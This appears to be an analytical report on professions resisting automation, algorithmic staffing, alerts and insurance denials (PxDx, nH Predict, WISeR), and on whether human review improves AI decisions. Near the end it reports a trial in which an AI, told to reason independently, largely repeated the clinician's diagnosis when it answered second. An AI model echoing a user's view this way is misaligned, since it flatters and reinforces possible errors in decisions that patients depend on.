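| Campaign | Regulator or other body with a veto | Safety in doubt | Savings | Public sympathy | Members united | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedasys | FDA, which approved it with limits | Partly | Large for insurers, none for clinics | Little sign of it | Mostly | Withdrawn after 17 months on sale |
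| Third crew member, 1981 | Federal regulators, who already allowed two | Task force thought not | Large for airlines | Little sign of it | Yes | Pilots lost permanently |
| One pilot in the cruise | EASA, which requires two | Yes | Large on long flights | Probably strong | Yes | On hold since June 2025 |
| AI therapy | State legislatures | Yes | Large for clients | Strong | Apparently | Bans in several states, though general chatbots remain |
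| Online eye test | State legislatures | In 2016, less so now | Moderate for customers | Little sign of it | Optometrists yes, eye physicians no | Banned in South Carolina, sold in 35 states |
| Writers and AI | None | Not a safety issue | Potentially large for studios | Strong | Yes in 2023 | Limits on studios until 2030 |

In every row where a profession kept a technology off the market, a public body had the power to keep it out. But the pilots' campaign failed in 1981 even though a public body had that power. The rule already in force seems to matter more, because whoever wants to change it has to do the persuading. Therapists and radiologists therefore have less reason to worry than software developers, who have no such rule.

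Doubts about safety explain the European decision on pilots much better than they explain the South Carolina law. EASA tied its decision to what cockpits can do, so a cockpit that could detect a sleeping or sick pilot and land the plane automatically would weaken the case against single-pilot cruise. Federal clearance did not change the South Carolina law, because a legislature doesn't have to reconsider when the evidence improves. Legislators can also switch sides, as Texas lawmakers did when they exempted legal software that a lawyers' committee had succeeded in getting barred. A profession whose objections are really about safety should prefer a regulator that reviews evidence over a statute.

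Who gets the savings from automation matters more than how large they are. The sedation machine Sedasys could have saved insurers a lot of money, but insurers did not decide whether to buy it. Airlines would keep what they saved on pilots, so they and aircraft manufacturers have a reason to try again to reduce crews.

Therapists and writers had the public on their side, but the optometrists won without it. Every optometrist in the state follows a bill about eye charts and few voters do, roughly as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. Unity may be necessary, but it isn't enough by itself, since the pilots were united in 1981 and lost. Radiologists will find it harder to oppose autonomous reading together while some of them sell AI-assisted scans. Eye physicians in South Carolina were also divided, and a few of them used the online test and testified for the company that offered it.

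Six disputes are too few to separate the effects of five causes, particularly when several causes occur together. The table also covers only disputes that people remember, so it would leave out a profession that quietly persuaded a hospital not to buy a machine, or one that accepted automation without protest.

None of these campaigns shows a profession dropping its objections because its members started to profit. Anesthesiologists earned no fees from Sedasys. Doctors who reviewed the eye test's results earned some income, but much less than a shop could make on a pair of frames. The ASA softened once the FDA had limited Sedasys to simple cases, and Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who had chaired the committee that reviewed it, told Gapinski he was disappointed to see it go, but by then it was a much smaller threat to his colleagues.

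### Blocked or abandoned?

When nobody can buy a technology, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a profession blocked it or its maker gave up on it. Each side also has a reason to misdescribe what happened, since a professional society may claim a victory it didn't win, and a company may prefer to blame a lobby than admit that customers weren't interested.

The best way to check whether a campaign stopped a product is to look at places where the profession had no power to block it. Opternative sold its test in South Carolina for two years, stopped when the state's law took effect, and kept selling it elsewhere, so the law clearly blocked it. Sedasys is harder to classify. It was approved in Europe and Canada, where the ASA had much less influence, three years before it was approved in the United States. If it sold poorly in those markets too, the ASA's campaign can't have been the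 main cause of its failure, but Johnson & Johnson wouldn't release the sales figures.

No one sells single-pilot cruise yet, so the comparison can't be made. If airlines decide that the new cockpits would cost more than the pilots they replace, Airbus may drop the idea, and the unions could reasonably but wrongly take the credit.

Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, shut down on 30 June 2025. Its founder mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorization. Pritzker signed the Illinois law a month later. If Woebot had closed after that, many people would probably have counted the shutdown as the therapists' first success.

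## When employers and insurers override the professional

The campaigns over sedation machines and online eye tests concerned products that would have done part of a professional's job. A hospital or an insurer can instead leave the professional in the job and change her working conditions. A nurse may decide that a patient needs an hour of her time, but if her employer has staffed the ward on the assumption that he needs 20 minutes, she has to take the other 40 from other patients. A doctor may order the injection he thinks best, but the insurer may decline to pay for it. Neither the employer nor the insurer has forbidden anything, but the patient may still not get the care the professional chose.

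### Scores and alerts on the ward

Many hospitals use software to estimate acuity, meaning how much nursing each patient needs, and set staffing to match. Suppose the software estimates that each of 24 patients on a ward needs five hours of nursing a day. That makes 120 hours, or ten 12-hour shifts, so the ward gets five nurses by day and five by night, each with about five patients. If the patients really need six hours each, the ward should have six nurses at a time, with four patients each. A nurse who can see that the estimate is too low can't make up for it with her own judgment at the bedside, because the hospital hasn't scheduled a sixth nurse.

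In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, an American nurses' union, half the respondents said their employer used software to calculate acuity, or how much care each patient needs, from electronic records. More than two-thirds of those nurses said the results didn't match their own assessments, partly because the software ignored patients' emotional and educational needs. The union campaigns for more nurses, and its respondents chose to take part, so the survey can't show how often the scores are wrong. A hospital could easily check by having nurses record their own estimates before seeing the software's. Nobody seems to have published a large study of this kind.

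Alerts work differently, by making it harder to disagree than to agree. A clinician can usually accept an alert with a click, but may have to type a reason or find a supervisor to dismiss it. In 2023 Lisa Bannon of the Wall Street Journal reported that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, got an alert that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe was sure the alert was false, because the patient's leukaemia could raise the same blood counts. But the hospital's rules required her to follow the protocol unless a doctor agreed to override it, so she drew blood, and the patient turned out not to have sepsis. The rule was sensible in purpose, since sepsis can kill within hours, but Beebe objected to having to act against her own judgment without knowing why the software had flagged the patient.

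She had reason to doubt such alerts in general. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model, made by the records company Epic, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It flagged 18 percent of the stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Epic disputed the study and later revised the model.

Doctors often dismiss automated alerts. Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a sepsis alert system at five hospitals and found that clinicians evaluated 89 percent of its alerts but confirmed only 38 percent of those. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the system, but that is unlikely to have led them to overstate how often clinicians rejected its alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers in outpatient care overrode 53 percent of about 157,000 drug-safety alerts,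 and reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate. So having to give a reason doesn't stop doctors from overriding alerts, and they often override good ones.

Nurses have less freedom than doctors to override an algorithm. In a 2023 National Nurses United survey of 1,042 nurses, 24 percent said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Only 17 percent of this group could override the algorithm themselves, while 31 percent weren't allowed to and 34 percent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The group is small, about 250 nurses, but the difference from the doctors is large. Whether a professional can dismiss an alert depends at least as much on the employer's rules as on holding a licence.

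Nurses won one strong protection against staffing software before most hospitals had the software. A California law of 1999 led to a limit of five patients per nurse on ordinary medical and surgical wards, and hospitals must add staff if patients are sicker. The software can therefore raise the number of nurses but can't lower it below the legal minimum. The state's health department can fine hospitals that break the rule. Linda Aiken and colleagues (2010) estimated that surgical deaths would have been 14 percent lower in New Jersey and 11 percent lower in Pennsylvania if hospitals there had staffed their wards as California's did. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the states may explain part of the estimated reduction.

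California's limit on patients per nurse resembles a cap on how many scans a radiologist may sign. Nurses campaigned for it, which counts against the prediction that professions will protect their right to sign off on work but neglect the time needed to do so. But a staffing limit creates jobs for nurses, whereas a cap on scans could cut radiologists' pay. Hospitals also fight hard against such limits, and Massachusetts voters rejected one in 2018.

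### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

Insurers decide whether to pay for care through a process called utilization review, and many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, had met this requirement with a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that it thought justified them. The software flagged any claim that didn't match the list. A licensed doctor employed by Cigna then signed a batch of denials without opening the patients' files, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

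Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each and about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors for those two months. Cigna also sent each doctor a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

The speed mattered because it made small claims worth denying. Former executives told PropPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had cost even $200 to process, the company would have spent $3.6 million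 to save $2.4 million. The rule that a doctor must review each denial had therefore protected patients with small claims, because doctors' time is expensive. PxDx kept the doctor's signature but removed nearly all of the time, so those patients lost that protection.

PxDx was a matching list, far simpler than a language model, so review in name only doesn't depend on advanced AI. PxDx also shows that doctors will provide such review for a salary. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal.

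Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and denied nobody care, because the review took place after the treatment. The review could not block treatment already given, but a patient who has just paid $350 for a blood test may well refuse the next one.

No court has decided whether PxDx was lawful. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and a federal judge, Dale Drozd, let part of the case proceed in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He has also agreed with Cigna that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026,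 according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The trial is set for 30 November 2027, and a similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

### nH Predict and the date of the next review

The case against UnitedHealth is harder to judge, because the company denies that software made any of the decisions. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, which UnitedHealth ran with Medicare's money. According to the complaint, the plan stopped paying for his rehabilitation in a nursing home after 19 days, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care before he died the next year. His estate and other families allege that the insurer used nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need to stay, in place of doctors' judgment, and that more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed.

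That figure isn't an error rate, because according to the complaint itself, only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If 1,000 people lose coverage and two appeal and win, their success is little evidence about the other 998, who may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the process. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses, physical therapists and other licensed staff. They may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors, reviews the case and decides. UnitedHealth states that these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the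 program to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review whether a patient should stay.

Even on this account, the program can influence how long patients stay. If it predicts 14 days, a coordinator may schedule a review for day 14 when she would otherwise have waited until day 20. A doctor still decides whether to end coverage, but does so six days earlier than without the prediction. This effect is milder than what the families allege, and the earlier review could be good care if the patient is ready to go home.

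More serious evidence comes from the health news site STAT, which reported in November 2023 that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the program projected. For a 20-day projection, that is less than five hours. A coordinator with that target could formally overrule the program, but at some risk to her job. If the report is accurate, naviHealth took away most of the judgment it had hired licensed professionals to exercise.

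The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and documents showing whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. Elkins also noted a 2024 Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the program. The rise can't be attributed to nH Predict alone, because naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures, and UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the program for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care, which also treat patients after a hospital stay.

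The legal basis of the case is narrow. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act displaces state law. He kept the contract claims because UnitedHealth's own plan documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. The families can therefore enforce human judgment only because the company promised it in writing, and an insurer could presumably leave that promise out of its next documents. In May 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

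### Medicare pays vendors for denials

Many older Americans choose traditional, government-run Medicare because it rarely requires doctors to ask permission before treating them. In January 2026 the government began testing such a requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model requires review of 13 kinds of service, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, and is due to run for six years. A technology company in each state uses AI to review the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, says AI doesn't make the final decision, and a licensed clinician must recommend any refusal to pay (Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*).

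Doctors can skip the request, but then the company reviews the claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays. It can earn a fee for a denial then too. The formula published by CMS bases the company's fee on the spending it has averted. The agency discounts that amount, multiplies it by a payment rate, and adjusts the result for accuracy and speed. A law firm's guide, the *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, points out that this departs from prior authorization laws, which generally restrict paying reviewers according to what they decide.

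If the company's share were 10 percent of the cost of each treatment it refused, it would earn $30 for refusing a $300 injection and $2,000 for refusing a $20,000 skin graft product, and nothing for approving either. The company loses the fee if the doctor resubmits the request and wins approval within 120 days, according to the National Law Review. This safeguard depends on doctors' persistence. If a company refuses 100 requests, 30 of them wrongly, and doctors successfully resubmit all 30, it gets paid for 70. If doctors have time to resubmit only ten, it gets paid for 90, including 20 that it should have approved. CMS has also said it will penalize companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates (HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026)), but the appeal rate also falls when doctors give up.

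There is a serious case for checking doctors' decisions, though, and the best example on the WISeR list is skin substitutes, which doctors apply to slow-healing wounds. By KFF's count, Medicare's average spending per service on them rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* gives spending per person as $143 in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma, a gap that a difference in wound rates probably doesn't explain. The clinics that apply these products profit from them, so the treating doctor's judgment can't be assumed to serve the patient. But Medicare also cut its price for skin substitutes nationwide in January 2026, which removes much of the incentive to overuse them without overruling any doctor.

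Use of the listed services has fallen. In a research letter in JAMA, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Epidural injections fell by 15.0 percent more in the WISeR states, and the other listed services by 19.5 percent more, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services that didn't need approval showed no significant change, so the new requirement very probably caused the drop. But Neprash said the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the lost care had been wasteful or necessary. The drop itself doesn't show which, because a program that refused requests at random would also have reduced use.

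Patients' accounts suggest that some of the lost care was wanted and some of the delay was pointless. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for a spinal injection every quarter for several years. In 2026 he made the trip twice to get one injection, and the clinic then wanted him back to fill in a form, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). Abe Sutton, who directs the centre running the pilot, told reporters that it aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records, which TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes. They show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or corrective plans,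 over problems that included late responses and technical failures. Doctors had made similar complaints to CBS News.

Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. Officials estimated that 62 percent of Texas requests were approved on the first try, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter that relays Washington Post reporting. Some of the rest presumably lacked paperwork. But by approving the easy requests, the software also determines which ones a clinician reviews. The clinician knows the software didn't approve them, and so may not judge them independently, even if the software never denies care itself.

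Congress has had one chance to stop WISeR. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, determined that CMS should have submitted the program as a rule. That allowed opponents to seek repeal through a resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, without the usual 60 votes to end debate (Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026)). On 16 July senators voted 50 to 46 against taking up the resolution (US Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026)). The vote followed party lines (Becker's *Senate Republicans block effort to repeal Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*), so we can infer little from it about the evidence. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and could try again with an ordinary bill, which the president could veto.

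Doctors outside the pilot are worried too. In an AMA survey, 61 percent were concerned about insurers' growing use of AI in prior authorization (TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*). These are the people whose requests insurers refuse, and the figure doesn't show how often AI causes a refusal. The AMA's June 2026 policy asks for laws that would supply some of the missing facts by making insurers disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind an adverse decision. It also asks for audits whenever a model or its training data changes significantly (AMA). A bill that won a unanimous vote in July would make Medicare Advantage plans report their denial rates to the government, according to Medical Economics (2026). Neither measure would reveal how long a doctor spent on each denial, the figure that exposed PxDx.

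### What the new laws require

State legislators have responded faster than the courts. KFF reports that eight states passed laws on automated denials in 2026, and California passed one on clinicians' independent judgment. KFF also lists earlier laws in California and Texas.

| Law | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, in force since 2025 | A licensed doctor or other competent clinician must make any denial on medical grounds. Software must take account of the patient's own history and can't rely only on group data. | The state's managed care and insurance departments |
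| Texas SB 815, passed in 2025 | Insurers may not use an algorithm or AI to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". | The Texas Department of Insurance, which can audit insurers' systems (Texas Medical Association) |
| Eight state laws of 2026 | Insurers may not rely solely on AI or automated systems to deny or reduce coverage. | Usually the state's insurance regulator |
| California's 2026 law on clinical AI | Health facilities must ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI. | Presumably the health department, which licenses hospitals |
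| California SB 351, in force since 2026 | Private equity groups and hedge funds may not interfere with the judgment of doctors or dentists, for example by setting how many patients they see. | The state attorney general |

The word "solely" weakens these laws. Cigna never relied solely on software, since a licensed doctor signed every denial, so an insurer could argue that PxDx complied with all eight of the 2026 laws. It would have more trouble in California, because a doctor who hasn't opened the file can't have considered the patient's history. Texas is stricter still because its law covers decisions made even partly by software, and a matching list that decides which claims to refuse seems to qualify. But insurers there can probably still use software to sort claims for a human reviewer, and only an audit would show whether the reviewer does more than sign.

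State insurance laws also don't protect many patients. Well over half of Americans with health insurance through work are in plans their employers fund themselves, and a federal law, ERISA, generally keeps states from regulating those plans. Another federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so none of the state laws on denials would have helped Gene Lokken. Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on the individual patient and to have a suitable clinician review denials, but CMS enforces these rules, and patients generally can't sue to enforce them.

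California's new law on clinical AI is the only one in the table that would apply directly to Melissa Beebe's situation. Whether it helps nurses like her depends on how the state interprets independent judgment. The law will help her little if a hospital can comply by adding a box where she can type her objection. It would help considerably if the hospital had to let her dismiss the alert without a doctor's permission and couldn't discipline her for a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

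Bans on the corporate practice of medicine are much older. Most states have some version of the rule that a company can't practise medicine or control how doctors practise it, although many exempt hospitals. Investors get round the rule by finding a cooperative doctor to own the practice on paper and signing a contract under which their management company runs it. Like the doctor who signs a batch of denials, this owner meets a legal requirement for a professional but contributes only a name. State medical boards and attorneys general can act against such arrangements but seldom do.

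Oregon tried to close this gap in 2025 with SB 951, which restricts management companies from owning or controlling the practices they manage. The law takes full effect for existing companies in 2029. It also voids many of the agreements that stop doctors from joining a competitor. This might do more for doctors' independence than the ownership rules, because a doctor who can work elsewhere nearby can more easily refuse an employer's demands. In June 2026 the AMA endorsed physician ownership and opposed contracts that give non-licensed companies "direct or de facto control", according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. Ownership by doctors doesn't remove the profit motive, as the clinics that profited from skin substitutes show, but it does mean that the person who profits has a licence to lose.

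### Does the duty survive?

A professional still has a legal duty when someone else controls the money. Lois Wickline had surgery on the arteries of her leg in the 1970s, and her doctor asked California's public insurance programme for eight more days in hospital. It approved four. He discharged her without protest, her condition worsened at home, and surgeons had to amputate the leg. She sued the state and won, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 1986. The court wrote that a doctor who accepts a payer's limit against his own judgment "cannot avoid his ultimate responsibility for his patient's care".

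Payers are often better protected from lawsuits than doctors. In *Aetna v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court ruled that patients in employers' plans governed by ERISA can't use state negligence law to sue an insurer that refuses to pay. They can sue for the benefit, but generally not for the harm the refusal caused. So when a refusal injures a patient, the easiest person to sue may be the treating doctor who didn't contest it strongly enough. That is close to Elish's crumple zone, although the doctor in Wickline's case could have appealed.

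A duty to appeal protects patients much less if one doctor must make dozens of requests a week. Appealing each refusal takes unpaid time, and the WISeR companies keep their fees when doctors give up. In practice, a treating doctor's duty probably holds only for the few patients whose refusals she has time to appeal. A nurse's duty holds if she can dismiss an alert or if the law limits how many patients she has. For an insurer's doctor who clears 50 denials in ten seconds, the duty no longer has any practical effect.

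The profession is partly responsible for that last failure. The AMA has long held that deciding whether care is medically necessary is the practice of medicine, and in 1997 an Arizona appeals court agreed that the state medical board could review an insurer's medical director over his refusal to approve gallbladder surgery. If a board can discipline a doctor for treating patients without examining them, it could also discipline one for denying claims without reading them, at least in states that follow Arizona. Cases in which a board has punished a doctor for denying claims too quickly are hard to find. The AMA directs its campaign at insurers and their software, but it could also ask medical boards to act against the doctors who sign denials for insurers, which would need no new statute in Arizona.

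The lawsuits could settle the factual question for two insurers. If naviHealth's records show that coordinators who departed from the program's projections got worse evaluations than coordinators with similar patients who followed them, its claim that humans exercised judgment would mean very little. If the evaluations were the same, the claim would be credible.

Medicare could test whether pay influences a licensed reviewer's judgment by changing how it pays the WISeR companies. It could switch them from a share of savings to a flat fee per request, one state at a time and in random order. Independent doctors who didn't know the payment method would then re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that patients never appealed. If wrongful refusals fell after the switch, the clinicians who signed them had been deciding partly according to how their employer was paid. If nothing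 changed, the complaint against WISeR would be about its delays and software, and the requirement of a licensed clinician would look stronger than its critics think.

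## Whether a required human reviewer improves the decision

Most laws and policies on AI in the professions, from the AMA's rule on qualified humans to Medicare's WISeR model, require a licensed person to review what the software produces. Policymakers generally assume that this review makes decisions better, or at least no worse. Whether they are right depends on how often the software is wrong and on what the reviewer does with its right and wrong answers.

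### When a reviewer helps

Emanuel's example of a doctor who overrules good software can be turned into a general rule. Suppose the AI errs at a rate *e*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *o* of its correct results. She lowers the error rate only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*

A reviewer can raise the error rate even if she leaves 97 percent of the software's correct results alone. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the reviewer corrects 20 percent of its errors and overturns 3 percent of its correct results. In 1,000 cases the software makes 50 errors, and she corrects 10 of them, which leaves 40. But she also overturns 28.5 of the 950 correct results on average. The total is then 68.5 errors, so the error rate rises from 5 percent to 6.85 percent.

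In other words, *c* must be more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times *o*, a multiple that grows quickly as the software improves. Because *c* can't exceed 100 percent, even a reviewer who corrects every error will make the decisions less accurate overall if they overturn correct results too often.

| AI's error rate | *c* must exceed *o* by a factor of | Most correct results a perfect error-catcher can overturn |
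|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 25% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.1% |

A reviewer who signs everything unread has a *c* and an *o* of zero, so the error rate doesn't change, but the review still costs money and misleads patients about who decided. A hurried reviewer who occasionally overrules good software on a hunch can do more damage than one who never looks.

Like Emanuel's arithmetic, the formula treats all errors as equally bad. In the example, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and causes 28.5, so she is still worth having if the errors she corrects are on average more than 2.85 times as harmful as the ones she causes. She also reviews every case in the example, although software errors tend to cluster in the hard ones. If the software can pick out 100 doubtful cases that contain 40 of its 50 errors, its error rate in that group is 40 percent, and *c* only has to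 be more than 1.5 times *o* for review to reduce errors. If the same reviewer looked at only those 100 cases, she would correct 8 errors and cause 1.8, and the overall error rate would fall to 4.38 percent.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main experiments on doctors.

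Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists thought a new AI product had produced the ratings, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

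These results give rough values for *c* and *o*. The inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20 percent of the wrong suggestions and overturned about 20 percent of the right ones. With 30 percent of the suggestions wrong, as in the 40 test cases, they would have raised the error rate to about 38 percent, while the very experienced group would have lowered it to about 29 percent. If only 5 percent of the suggestions had been wrong, even the very experienced group would have raised the error rate, because their *c* was 2.6 times their *o* and would have had to be 19 times as large to break even. These estimates probably exaggerate the harm, because radiologists often differ by one step on the scale without any effect on the patient.

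A smaller study suggests that *c* depends on what the reviewer has already seen. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Working alone, they typically found 71 percent of the cancers the AI had missed, but with its prompts they found 39 percent. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic.

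Training doesn't reliably keep wrong AI advice from impairing a reviewer's judgment. In a randomized trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when a language model gave them deliberately wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Explanations don't reliably prevent the problem either. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

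In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to AI. So part of the problem is how people take advice from anyone. Most advice from good software is also right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

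### Experiments on written cases and other set tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Emanuel and his co-authors relied on in JAMA, pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The combination did better than either alone when humans outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

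Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), based on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI alone, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with the researchers checking 30 papers at each stage. Comparing against the better of the two is also slightly harsh, because whichever scored higher in a small experiment was probably a little lucky, and a hospital has to choose between the doctor and the software before it knows which is better.

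In the best-known trial with doctors, held in late 2023, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. They scored a median of 76 percent, against 74 percent for the others, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent (Sánchez). The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from access to the model. Still, if the physicians had been able to recognize the better answer when they saw it, they would have scored much closer to 92 percent. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 saved little time, averaging 519 seconds a case against 565 for the others.

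Doctors working with AI have done better in later trials, but these trials have not shown that they outperform the AI alone. In a second trial by Goh's group, on patient management decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and again did no better than GPT-4 alone (*AI Consilium*). In a 2026 trial of 70 clinicians by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, participants scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 percent when it gave its opinion second, and 75 percent with conventional resources (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*).

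The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the clinician's 48 percent of the time when it went second and 3 percent when it went first, even though it had been instructed to reason independently (The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*). A chatbot asked to confirm a doctor's diagnosis may therefore repeat her opinion and make her more certain of it.

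Liu and Wu tested the professional norm itself in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They gave 96 Chinese physicians ten written cases. For each case, the physicians recorded a diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's advice and could then revise it. Before starting, some read that they bore full responsibility for the result, others read that they shared it equally with the AI's developers, and a control group read nothing about responsibility.

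Physicians with full responsibility got 59.6 percent of diagnoses right, almost the same as the control group's 59.2 percent. Those who shared responsibility equally got 49.6 percent right, though this drop could be chance. A fourth group did best, with 71.7 percent right. The system reminded these physicians of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed.

Each group had only 24 physicians, and reading a statement on a screen is a weak substitute for answering to a medical board. Still, the result is some evidence against the protective view that people look more carefully when they are responsible for the outcome. It is also a reason to be cautious about the AMA's October framework on shared liability, since doctors who know that somebody else shares the blame may check less.

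Few trials have tested doctors reviewing the newest models' output. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and three other systems on 150 simulated consultations, but had no group of physicians working with a model. Reviewers should find it harder to help as models improve, since *e* falls, but the trials that could confirm this mostly use models at least a generation old.

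### Results in care

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized trials of language models have used written cases or structured tasks. Whoever writes a case has already done part of the doctor's job by choosing which facts to include. Real patients may forget things, have more than one illness or skip their pills, so trials with real patients deserve more weight, even when the software is older.

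The largest trial is MASAI, which studied breast screening in 105,934 women in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The software also marked suspicious areas. With AI, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent less reading (Sánchez).

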